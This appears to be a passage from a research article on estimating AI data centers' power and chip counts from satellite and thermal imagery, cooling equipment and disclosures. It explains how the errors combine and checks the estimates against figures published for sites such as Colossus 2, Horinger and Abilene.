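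Uniform warmth is ambiguous too, because chillers that share a water loop can all be warm while the hall is only partly full. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reported in late 2025 that every heat exchanger at Abilene's first two buildings was warm, and called both buildings fully operational. Epoch AI dates the full operation of Building 2 to December 24. SynMax's observation and Epoch AI's date could both be correct. Heat also can't identify a chip. SynMax described it as definitive evidence of AI work on Nvidia's GB200 systems, but the GB200s were known from company announcements.

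### Thermal images from orbit

Satellites can image sites where nobody can fly a drone. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air quality team, found that a QTS data center in Atlanta was visibly warmer than its surroundings in an image from the public Landsat 8 satellite. Landsat's thermal detectors have a resolution of about 100 meters, so the building covers only a few pixels. A single image can't show whether the heat comes from the servers or from sunlight absorbed by a dark roof. The team plans to study how heat signatures change over time, which would be more informative.

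The sharpest commercial thermal images come from HotSat-2, a satellite owned by the British company SatVu. It reached orbit in March 2026, more than two years after its predecessor failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that commercial service began in June. The satellite's resolution is 3.5 meters, so each pixel covers about 12 square meters. That is fine enough to distinguish adjacent rows of chillers, but a chiller fan would fill only about a twentieth of a pixel.

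Few thermal satellite images of data centers are public. UP42's *SatVu*, a page in an online catalog of satellite data, shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene. The best-described image is older and shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) reported that warm chillers and transformers distinguished the active parts of the mine from the dormant ones. SatVu presented the image as near-real-time in December 2025, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* concluded that the company's earlier satellite had most likely taken it in 2023.

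HotSat-2 has since detected heat along a gas export plant's rows of fan-cooled heat exchangers (SatVu, *Hot or Not*). These work much like a data center's dry coolers, so the satellite should be able to detect when a large air-cooled site switches on. Clouds block thermal infrared, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises monitoring "regardless of weather".

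### Turning heat into megawatts

Neither SynMax nor SatVu converts the heat in these images into megawatts. Researchers have tried to do so for industrial cooling towers, partly to estimate production at suspected weapons plants. Savannah River National Laboratory (2015) describes a model that uses the temperature of the air leaving a tower, taken from a thermal image, to calculate how much heat the tower is removing.

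Small temperature errors can greatly change the heat estimate. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) found that temperatures read from thermal images needed corrections of about 1 to 9 °C. If the outside wet-bulb temperature is 25 °C, each kilogram of saturated air leaving the tower carries away about 24 kilojoules of heat at 30 °C and about 53 at 35 °C, so reading 30 °C as 35 °C would more than double the estimate. The analyst also needs the airflow, which depends on fan speeds that a thermal image doesn't show.

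Sobecki (2023), in *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images*, estimated a tower's heat output from its visible plume with an average error of 6–12%, depending on the weather data. That is accurate enough to be useful for an AI data center. But the method needs a visible plume, which rules out air-cooled sites, and the plumes from a long row of towers may merge.

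Even a perfect heat measurement would show only the power in use at that moment, which depends on both the number of servers and how busy they are. Repeated measurements would help, because the highest reading sets a minimum for the installed equipment, as a metered peak does. Satellite measurements of turbine exhaust, like those by Gauld and colleagues at Southaven, can follow changes in generation but also cannot separate the number of servers from how busy they are.

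Moving fans, vapor and warm coils are therefore good evidence that a building is on, but they don't reliably show how much of it is on. They can still narrow the estimate on a campus with several buildings, because an analyst can exclude each building that shows no activity. At Horinger, leaving out Building 2 lowers the total from 216 to 170 MW. The best evidence for the share of racks in use inside a running building is a meter reading or a specific statement from the owner of the chips. Without either, it is safer to give the full-building count as a maximum than to present 76% as a measurement.

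## How errors combine along the chain

An analyst estimates the chip count by multiplying and dividing several uncertain numbers. If the estimates of IT power and occupancy are 40% and 20% too high, respectively, the chip count is 68% too high. More often, some inputs are too high and others too low, so the final error is smaller than the worst case. If the separate errors are independent, a simple rule gives the likely size of the combined error.

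### Errors as factors

Suppose a cooling model estimates a building's power at 100 MW, and the true figure could be anywhere from half to twice that. In percentages, the error runs from −50% to +100%, which makes the high side look twice as bad as the low side. Expressed as a factor, the error is up to 2 in either direction. Percentages also don't add up along a chain, since two steps that are each 40% too high make the result 96% too high, not 80%.

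Errors in a chain of multiplications are better expressed as factors. If an estimate is within a factor of 1.4, the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.4 and the estimate multiplied by 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many chips each company has sold, describes its uncertainty this way. Most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median.

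Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

ln(chips) = ln(IT power capacity) + ln(occupancy) − ln(IT power per installed chip)

Doubling a number adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm and halving it subtracts 0.69, so errors by the same factor in either direction are the same size on a log scale. The minus sign in front of the last term reverses the direction of an error without changing its size, so if the assumed power per chip is too high by a factor of 1.4, the chip count is too low by the same factor.

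### The rule for independent errors

The chain adds logarithms, so if the errors in those logarithms are independent, their variances add. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the total logarithm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual standard deviations.

Analysts usually state a range instead of a standard deviation. If the error in a logarithm follows a bell curve, 80% of cases fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the center. An input that is within a factor f in 80% of cases therefore has a standard deviation of ln f / 1.28. Every term contains the same 1.28, so it cancels, and the combined factor F for an 80% range is:

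ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …)

The table applies this to a site where the analyst has estimated IT power from cooling equipment. The first range comes from Epoch AI, which calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, based on sites where it had another figure for comparison. The other three ranges are illustrative.

| Input | 80% range | ln f | (ln f)² |
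|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| Server and IT overheads | 1.15 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| Chip type | 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| Occupancy | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.033 |
| Sum | | | 0.279 |

The square root of 0.279 is 0.528, and e^0.528 is 1.70. The chip count is therefore within a factor of about 1.7 of the true value in 80% of cases. Multiplying the four worst cases gives 1.4 × 1.15 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 2.70.

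For a building with 100 MW of IT power capacity, 80% occupancy and GB200 chips, the central estimate is about 38,300 chips. The rule gives a range of 22,600 to 65,000, while setting all four inputs to the ends of their ranges gives 14,200 to 104,000. Each input has a 10% chance of exceeding the upper end of its range, so all four do so at once only one time in 10,000. The wider range covers about 98% of cases, compared with 80% for the narrower one.

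Because the rule squares the logarithms, the largest errors dominate the sum. IT power and chip type account for 81% of it. Knowing the overheads exactly would only reduce the combined range from 1.70 to 1.66, but identifying the chip would reduce it to 1.50.

The rule uses the effect of each input's uncertainty on the result, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty itself. To estimate Anthropic's computing capacity, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the company's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Quadrupling that share from 20% to 80% lowered the estimate by only 15%, because Trainium2 does not deliver much less computing per megawatt than the other chips.

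Analysts also have to state the probability that each range covers. To widen an 80% range to 90%, they multiply the logarithm of its factor by 1.645/1.282, so a factor of 1.4 becomes 1.54 and a factor of 1.7 becomes 1.97. Using an 80% range for one input and a 90% range for another in the same formula would give the second too much weight.

Computer simulation is an alternative that works for error distributions of any shape. The computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its estimates of AI chip components describes 90% intervals that leave out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results from 10,000 such runs.

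Epoch AI's simulation of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 can be used to test the simple rule, because Epoch AI published 90% ranges for both the inputs and the result. IT power ranges from 1,441 to 2,291 MW, a factor of 1.26 either side of the middle. The factor is 1.16 for IT overhead and 1.18 for the uncertain mix of chip generations. The rule combines these three factors into 1.38, while multiplying them gives 1.73. The simulated range for the result is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, a factor of 1.32 either side of its middle, which is much closer to the rule's answer than to the product. The rule's answer is slightly too wide, probably because the range for IT power is lopsided, for a reason explained below.

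### Errors that move together

Two errors with the same cause tend to point the same way. If ρ is the correlation between them, the rule gains a term:

(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + 2ρ × ln f₁ × ln f₂

For two inputs that are each accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the combined factor is 1.61 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1.79 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.96 if they always move together (ρ = 1). In the last case, multiplying the ranges gives the right answer.

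Hot weather can cause errors of this kind at a site that runs on gas turbines. An analyst might use the turbines' output at 59 °F and a peak PUE of 1.2, when on the hottest day the turbines deliver 10% less and the peak PUE is 1.4. Both mistakes raise the estimate of IT power, and together they make it 1.30 times the true value. Treating them as independent would give a factor of only 1.20.

Other errors partly offset each other. An analyst who assumes H100s in a hall of B200s uses a chip power of 0.7 kW instead of 1.2 kW, which alone would make the count 1.71 times too high. But the analyst also uses the H100's server overhead, 1.82 instead of 1.53, which lowers the count by a factor of 1.19, so the final count is 1.44 times too high. Entering chip power and server overhead into the rule as independent errors would give a factor of 1.76, so it is better to treat the chip and its server as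 a single input.

Whether offsetting errors cancel can depend on what the analyst is counting. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's revenue among its products, so revenue wrongly assigned to one generation is missing from another. For sales through October 2025, Epoch AI calculated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells, while Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed 4 million and 3 million. The total number of chips was only 2% too low. In H100e it was 7% too low, because each missing Blackwell counts for 2.5 Hoppers. (Epoch AI lists misallocated revenue as one possible explanation, along with prices that were slightly too high.)

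The correlation between errors is often a guess. Epoch AI treats the errors in its estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs as independent, but notes that the true correlation could be positive or negative. A mistake about Google's total purchases would push both estimates in the same direction, while a mistake about how Google divided its spending would raise one and lower the other.

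### Blunders

Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, which made its estimate roughly three to four times too high. If the cooling model's errors follow a bell curve with 80% of them within a factor of 1.4, an error of a factor of three or more should occur about once in 35,000 estimates. Analysts misidentify cooling equipment far more often than that, so the 1.4 figure understates the risk of large errors.

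A possible blunder, such as misidentifying the cooling, needs its own probability. Suppose that in the illustrative case, with its range of 1.7, there is a 10% chance that the analyst has made this mistake and the true figure is 3.5 times lower. The lower end of the 80% range then moves from 1.7 to about 2.4 times below the estimate, while the upper end hardly changes. With a 5% chance of a blunder, the lower end would be about 1.9 times below the estimate.

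Epoch AI treats an ambiguous megawatt figure the same way in its model of OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 without specifying whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to IT power. In the other 10% of draws, it divides the figure by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7, so the range for IT power extends further down than up.

Looking for a second source is usually better than guessing the probability of a blunder. If two independent estimates are each usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, ordinary errors would make them differ by a factor of three or more only about three times in a thousand. When a cooling model gives 1,500 MW and the generators imply 400 MW, the analyst should look for a mistake instead of averaging. The geometric mean, 775 MW, would be a poor estimate whichever source is right.

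### Biases that every site shares

Independent errors partly cancel in a national total because some site estimates are too high and others too low. With N sites of equal size, the relative error of the total shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. An error that shifts every estimate in the same direction doesn't shrink as more sites are added.

Epoch AI uses an IT overhead of 1.14 for every chip type. If the true average were 1.25, any chip count it calculates from IT power would be almost 10% too high, however many sites it covered. In the table, the overhead error of 1.15 from the illustrative case is shared by all sites, and the other three errors are independent from site to site.

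| Number of equal sites | 80% range from independent errors | 80% range with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| 25 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Going from 25 sites to 100 barely improves the estimate of the total. After that, a better figure for the overheads would help more than any number of new satellite images. Real sites also differ greatly in size, so errors at a few giant campuses can dominate the error in a national figure, even one that covers hundreds of sites.

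Some shared biases are temporary. While the overheating GB200 racks stood unused in early 2025, anyone who assumed the normal delay between sale and operation would have overestimated the number of working chips at many sites.

Adding up central estimates can also make the total too low. If an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by the same factor, the possible values extend further above it than below it in absolute terms, so their average is higher than the central estimate. When the 80% range extends a factor of 1.7 either way, the average is about 9% higher, and a sum of 100 such estimates can be expected to fall about 8% short of the true total. Simulating the total instead of adding central estimates avoids this bias.

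Shared errors matter less in comparisons between sites. If two sites use the same type of chip and the analyst overstates the power each chip needs, both counts are too low by the same factor and their ratio is still correct.

### Combining independent estimates

An analyst with two estimates of the same quantity can average their logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the estimates and taking the square root. If chillers suggest 70 MW of IT power and generators suggest 90 MW, the combined estimate is √(70 × 90), or 79 MW. When the two are equally reliable and independent, the error in the logarithm falls by √2:

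ln F = ln 1.4 / √2 = 0.238, so F = 1.27

Two estimates that are each accurate to within a factor of 1.4 therefore combine to give a result within a factor of about 1.27, or 63 to 101 MW in this example. A third estimate of the same quality would reduce the factor to 1.21. If the estimates are not equally reliable, each should be weighted by 1/(ln f)², where f is its error factor. An estimate with a factor of 1.2 would count about 3.4 times as much as one with a factor of 1.4, and the two together would have a factor of 1.17.

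The gain from combining the chiller and generator estimates depends on their errors being independent. The estimates can share an error if the owner has bought both chillers and generators for equipment that has not arrived. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined range would be a factor of 1.34 instead of 1.27, hardly better than a single estimate.

The highest of the six figures for Stargate Abilene was only 1.37 times the lowest. If six independent estimates each had an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the highest would typically be about 1.9 times the lowest. The Abilene sources must either be more accurate than that, which is plausible for the direct reports of power capacity, or depend partly on the same information. If several of them trace back to one design figure from the developer, their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right.

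Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total in two ways. One started from the disclosed power, and the other divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the price of renting chips. For the end of 2025, the power method gave 1.74 million H100e and the spending method gave 1.64 million, a difference of 6%. Each method has an error much larger than 6%, so the close agreement is partly luck. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 H100e respectively, a gap consistent with their stated errors. Epoch AI uses the power method for both years because the spending method requires more assumptions.

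### Huawei's Horinger campus, from cooling towers to H100 equivalents

In Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye used most of the chain. They had no disclosed power figure or chip count for the whole site. They began by deciding which buildings to include. The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. One building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling at all. The buildings in the other two zones had many more cooling units. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because it had so little cooling, and modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. That left four apparently complete buildings.

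The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power capacity for these four, and applying the 76% occupancy rate reduced this to 216 MW. The three buildings already running accounted for 170 MW of that.

The table gives the steps for each building. Epoch AI publishes running totals that already include the occupancy adjustment, so each building's figure is the difference between successive totals, and the capacities in the second column come from reversing the adjustment.

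| Building | IT capacity | After occupancy | H100e | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | 56 MW | 42 MW | 19,000 | by June 2025 |
| 4 (South) | 60 MW | 45 MW | 22,000 | by May 2026 |
| 5 (South) | 110 MW | 83 MW | 40,000 | by August 2026 |
| 2 (West) | 61 MW | 46 MW | 23,000 | expected December 2026 |

Cottier and Bye inferred each building's chips from what Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They assigned Building 1 a mix of the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and the other buildings only 910Cs. They estimated that the three operating buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which averages 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e. Adding the 910Bs brings the total to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

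Each end of that interval is a factor of 1.98 from the middle, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 for an 80% range. This happens to match the illustrative case. However, the interval extends down from 81,000 by a factor of 2.25 and up by a factor of only 1.74.

Cottier and Bye's article doesn't estimate how much each input contributes to the uncertainty, but changing one input at a time gives a reasonable idea of which inputs matter most.

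| Input | Range tried | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 1.54 times either way | 53,000–125,000 |
| Occupancy | 50–100% | 53,000–107,000 |
| IT power per 910C | 1.46–1.78 kW | 71,000–87,000 |
| Performance of a 910C | 0.76–0.79 H100e | 81,000–84,000 |
| Share of Building 5's chips running | 0–100% | 41,000–81,000 |

The range for cooling capacity is Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, widened from an 80% interval to a 90% interval. The range for occupancy is a guess, apart from the upper limit of 100%. The low end for the power of a 910C comes from Tom's Hardware, which puts Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system at 559 kW. The high end is ChinaTalk's figure of 600 kW for the same system, multiplied by the usual IT overhead of 1.14.

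If the first three inputs are independent, their errors combine to a factor of 1.76. Cooling capacity contributes almost 60% of the sum of squares, occupancy nearly 40%, and power per chip about 3%. Better data on Huawei's chips would therefore do little to narrow the interval, and a narrower guess for occupancy would increase the cooling model's share of the error. A meter reading would replace the estimates of both cooling capacity and occupancy, because it already reflects the equipment inside.

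The published factor of 1.98 is larger than 1.76, so Epoch AI must have allowed for something more, perhaps a wider range for the cooling model than 1.4. The long lower side also suggests that some inputs are more likely to reduce the total than raise it. One may be Building 5, which provides half of the H100e. Epoch AI first saw signs of operation there in August 2026, so some of its racks may not have had chips yet. Some of the equipment may also not be for AI, since Cottier and Bye expect the campus to serve a variety of users and infer only that a large part of it specializes in AI.

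The type of chip matters less here than in the illustrative case because Huawei makes the chips and owns the site. The 910Bs are all in Building 1, which provides 19,000 H100e. Even if Building 1 had half the computing that Epoch AI calculates, the total would fall by only 12%.

Starting from the wrong power rating could have caused a much larger error. Tom's Hardware gives 350 watts for a 910C package. Multiplying that by the GB200's combined overhead of 1.74 would give 0.61 kW per chip, or about 279,000 chips for 170 MW, which is two and a half times Epoch AI's count. The power of the whole 384-chip system is a safer starting point because it already covers the processors, switches and optical links around the chips.

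Cottier and Bye compared their count with Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them. That share is plausible, but the test is too weak to narrow the interval, because even the upper limit of 141,000 H100e would require only about 185,000 910Cs, or about a fifth of the total. The sales figure also combines estimates by outside analysts and is not a disclosure from Huawei.

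The interval is wide enough to cover a large error in the cooling model. If the true cooling capacity at Horinger were half what the model predicts, which Epoch AI considers possible based on product specifications, the total would be about 40,000 H100e. If the occupancy adjustment deducted the empty racks twice, the estimate is too low and the total should be about 107,000 H100e.

Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger. If Horinger's capacity were at the top of its interval, Colossus 2 would still have eight times as much, so Horinger would be far behind even then.

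Ranking the Chinese sites is harder. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e at another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may use. If that estimate had the same uncertainty as Horinger's and the errors were independent, Ulanqab would have about a three in four chance of being the larger site.

Epoch AI assumes 910Cs at both sites, so a mistake about the chip's performance would affect both and leave the ranking unchanged. But its figures imply 557 H100e per megawatt at Ulanqab and about 484 in the Horinger buildings that have only 910Cs. Nothing visible from above could explain the difference, so it probably comes from different assumptions about the same chip. At Horinger's ratio, Ulanqab would have about 107,000 H100e, and its lead would fall from 52% to 32%.

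## How the estimates compare with disclosed figures

According to FAS, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images could reliably show how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. Both later coauthored *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which starts from reported chip counts instead.

In 2024, there were few published figures to test the objection against. Since then, SpaceX, Oracle, Meta and Anthropic have published power figures or chip counts for large sites. At Colossus 2, where the chip type was public, an estimate based on cooling equipment came within about 15% of the owner's chip count. Images have been much less reliable for determining which chips a building contains and whether they are running.

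### The cooling model's record

Epoch AI reports near-exact results for two sites with known cooling capacity. Omaha may be one of them, but the match there is doubtful. At other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's estimates of IT power with other reference values, such as estimates based on the number of chips. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values.

A reference value based on a chip count is also an estimate, because it depends on assumed figures for power per chip and IT overhead. Meta's racks, for example, need about 15% less power per chip than Epoch AI assumes, so a reference value for Meta's site would be about 17% too high. A cooling estimate that matched it would be too high by the same amount.

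Epoch AI also tuned the model on the same sites. The range of 77% to 118% describes the model after tuning, which reduced the largest error. Models usually fit the data used to tune them better than they fit new data.

Epoch AI's usual error range, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, seems to partly allow for this. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single estimate has a 58% chance of landing between 77% and 118% of the true value, and five estimates would all do so about 6% of the time. Epoch AI is claiming less accuracy than it achieved in its own comparisons, which is sensible with so few sites. But the error range still needs to be tested on sites that weren't used in the tuning.

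### Colossus 2 and SpaceX's filing

The closest thing to such a test comes from the S-1 of SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centers. An American company has to file an S-1 before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so it is better evidence than a post on X.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing's figures for the site. The first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". The second has 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW, and the next phase was to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW. Including that phase, the total is at least 440,000 chips and 830 MW.

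Months earlier, in September 2025, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers beside the first cluster's building and Epoch AI had counted 121, and both put the capacity at about 200 MW. At 2.09 kW of IT power per chip, 200 MW would supply about 96,000 GB200s, 13% below SpaceX's figure. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI entry that already gave 110,000 GB200s, based partly on Elon Musk's posts. The test was therefore only partly blind, because anyone estimating the site's capacity could have known both the type and the number of chips.

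By June 2026, the site had far more cooling equipment, including large arrays of air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. The filing's mix of chips averages 2.19 kW per chip at full rating, so the cooling could support about 389,000 chips and the turbines about 411,000.

Both results are close to 440,000, but they don't confirm that SpaceX had installed that many chips by June. The filing described the last 220,000 chips as a future expansion, and Epoch AI concluded from the equipment outside that the expansion had taken place. The cooling equipment and turbines show only that the site could run roughly 440,000 chips.

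It is also unclear what SpaceX meant by "compute power". Epoch AI takes it to mean the power of the AI servers alone, so it multiplies the disclosed 830 MW by an assumed ratio of 1.14, the usual IT overhead, to get the 946 MW of IT power in its database. The images were only supporting evidence. The cooling estimate of 850 MW was 10% too low if Epoch AI's reading is right, and 2% too high if SpaceX meant all IT equipment.

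The filing is a limited test of Epoch AI's formula for converting power to chips, because it is unclear whether the 210 MW covers only servers or also switches and storage. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 chips gives 1.91 kW per chip. If the 210 MW covers only servers, the formula uses 1.83 kW per GB200 and gives a count 4% too high. If it also covers switches and storage, the formula uses 2.09 kW and gives a count 9% too low. Both errors are small, but Epoch AI chose the servers-only reading partly because the numbers fit, so the closer match is not independent support for the formula.

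### Why Epoch AI has two totals for Colossus 2

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye put the ratio of Colossus 2 to Huawei's Horinger campus at 14, which implies about 1.13 million H100e for Colossus 2. Later that month, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, about 30% more.

The two figures describe the site at different times. Cottier and Bye's ratio matches the 1,112,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) that Epoch AI had calculated for June. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gave the June power figure of 946 MW, while the later table gives 1,246 MW. The additional 300 MW and 363,000 H100e would correspond to about 143,000 more B200s or B300s, which have the same 8-bit performance.

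In August, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1,824,000 H100e by February 2027, once a third building was finished. The November figure is about halfway between the June total and that projection, which is consistent with an expansion still in progress. The figure could also reflect a correction to the old estimate, but the methods and the chips per megawatt hardly changed.

The update raises Colossus 2's capacity from 14 to 18 times Horinger's. It also moves Colossus 2 ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which ranked higher by power in the November 6 version, at 1,037 MW. Figures for sites growing this fast should be dated, and comparisons between sites should use figures from the same date.

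### More chips at Colossus 1 than the grid supply suggests

The cooling estimate for Colossus 1 was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW of facility power. FAS considered it consistent with the expected 300 MW, but agreement with such a wide range is weak evidence that the method is accurate. The analyst who wrote the FAS study had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the favorable comparison isn't an outside review.

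The range is wide partly because the site was replacing its cooling equipment. FAS used an image from October 2025 that showed both air-cooled chillers and new cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that by February 2026 the operator had disconnected or removed all the chillers and was relying on the towers alone. Adding together the chillers and towers in the October image could therefore have counted some old equipment along with its replacement.

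The evidence for the number of chips is good. Musk gave a breakdown on X of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, or 230,000 chips in total. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the whole site, it announced over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) also gave about 230,000 chips and 300 MW. Anthropic's number is probably the most useful check on Musk's, because a customer has its own reasons to know what it is renting.

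FAS used the older total of 200,000 chips, which leaves out the site's 30,000 GB200s. The GB200s make up 13% of the site's chips but provide about 27% of its computing performance.

The local utility agreed to supply 300 MW, but 230,000 chips running at their full rating would need 353 MW before any cooling. An analyst who started from the utility's figure and assumed a peak PUE of 1.2 would estimate about 163,000 chips, 29% too few.

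The chips can probably run on that supply because they rarely draw their full rating. The highest average draw that Newkirk and colleagues found for training on H100 servers was 76% of the rating. At that level, the IT equipment would draw about 268 MW, leaving a little over 30 MW for everything else, which is tight but possible with cooling towers. The site also has gas turbines and batteries for short peaks.

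Estimates made only a day apart could differ too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described the whole cluster as operational on September 16, 2025. Epoch AI lists only 209,000 H100e for September 17, down from 276,000 in July, and returns to the higher figure from November 7. It noted for September that the third substation did not appear to be connected and that some chillers were gone. Epoch AI was apparently estimating how much of the hardware the site could power and cool then, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues were describing what xAI had installed.

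### Calculated and disclosed chip counts

The table compares the chip counts at these two sites and the Meta site described earlier with the usual formula's estimates. All the estimates use the disclosed chip types and full power ratings.

| Site | Starting figure | Calculated chips | Disclosed chips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 200 MW of IT power, from chillers | 96,000 | 110,000 | −13% |
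| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 850 MW of IT power, from cooling | 389,000 | 440,000 | −12% |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 900 MW of IT power, from turbines | 411,000 | 440,000 | −6% |
| Colossus 1 | 300 MW of grid supply | 163,000 | 230,000 | −29% |
| Meta's GB200 cluster | 150 MW of facility power | 65,000 | 83,000 | −22% |

Every calculated count is lower than the disclosed figure. Five comparisons at three sites owned by two companies can't establish a general bias. But underestimates make sense, because operators short of power install more chips than the full power ratings allow.

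The errors are also larger for the two sites estimated from the power supply or facility power. Those calculations need a peak PUE as well, and the grid supply at Colossus 1 did not reflect what the hardware would need at full rating. The cooling equipment at Colossus 2 gave a better result, though SpaceX may have had reasons to install less cooling than the full ratings require. Epoch AI notes that mobile coolers could supplement the permanent equipment there.

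These comparisons don't test the estimates for companies that disclose less. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, Colossus 1 and 2 are among the few sites whose owner disclosed both the types and numbers of chips. Estimates for Google's and Amazon's own chips could easily have larger errors because the specifications for those chips are less complete.

### Abilene, where the timing was harder than the power

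Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the facility power per building at Stargate Abilene. Its six figures ranged from 5% below that value to 29% above it. The evidence includes the site's substations, turbines and cooling equipment, as well as company reports. In its methodology, Epoch AI does not say which source each figure came from, so the spread doesn't show whether the cooling model did better or worse than the other methods.

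The chosen value appears to come from the number of chips. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to the database, shows that each pair of newly opened buildings added 100,800 B300s, or 50,400 per building, which is exactly 700 racks of 72 chips. That many GB200s would need about 105 MW of IT power, or 147 MW after multiplying by Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4. Crusoe's 2024 impact report had also given a number of GPUs, so Epoch AI didn't need to infer the count from images.

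Epoch AI published a total of 421 MW for four buildings, or about 105 MW each. Oracle later gave a figure of 103 MW per building, which is only 2% lower. Because Epoch AI published first, the match is good support for its assumed power per chip. It is weaker evidence about actual consumption, because both figures describe what the buildings can supply.

Epoch AI made much larger errors about when the buildings started running. It had expected the first four to be operating by April 1, 2026. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI went back to counting only the first two after Oracle's post of April 22, so its figure had been twice the true one for three weeks.

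In the autumn the error was an undercount instead. Oracle announced on September 10 that six buildings were ready, but Epoch AI's database still counted four until October 28, so its total was a third too low for those seven weeks. An analyst who knew each building's power to within 2% could therefore still get the number of working chips badly wrong.

### Errors in the type of chip and the purpose of a building

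Heim and Pilz's objection about chip type has held up better than their objection about power. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, in eastern China. The estimated IT power fell only slightly, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents.

The revision came entirely from a different guess about which chips the data center holds. Epoch AI had estimated 100,700 Ascend 910Cs. It now estimates only 22,800, together with 33,300 older 910Bs, 33,100 of a newer Huawei chip called the 950PR, and 83,600 H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. By this estimate, nearly half of the 172,800 chips are Nvidia's even though the data center is named after Huawei, which could not have been discovered from outside the building.

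The Wuhu revision shows how far an estimate can move when the power stays the same, though both figures are estimates and the new one may not be right. A factor of 1.8 is larger than the error Epoch AI expects from its cooling model in 80% of cases. Epoch AI revised its estimate for Horinger on the same day. The chip types there were less in doubt, and estimated computing capacity fell only from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e, mostly because Epoch AI lowered its power estimate.

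Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was wrong about which buildings contained AI chips. It included five existing data centers because Epoch AI believed Meta had refitted them with 129,000 H100s. In April 2026, an industry expert familiar with the project told Epoch AI that the H100s were in other buildings and that the site's first tent-like building was not for AI. Removing these buildings cut the planned total from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. The 129,000 chips may well exist, but assigning them to the wrong buildings made the estimate for the site too high.

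FAS suggests that satellite images might help more with estimating the number of chips if they are taken before a building gets its roof, when they could show where the rows of racks will go. An analyst could then count the rows and estimate the number of racks without relying on power. This would be a useful independent check, but FAS doesn't try it on a site with a known count, and the layout alone wouldn't identify the chips or show whether the racks were later filled.

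### Public supercomputers

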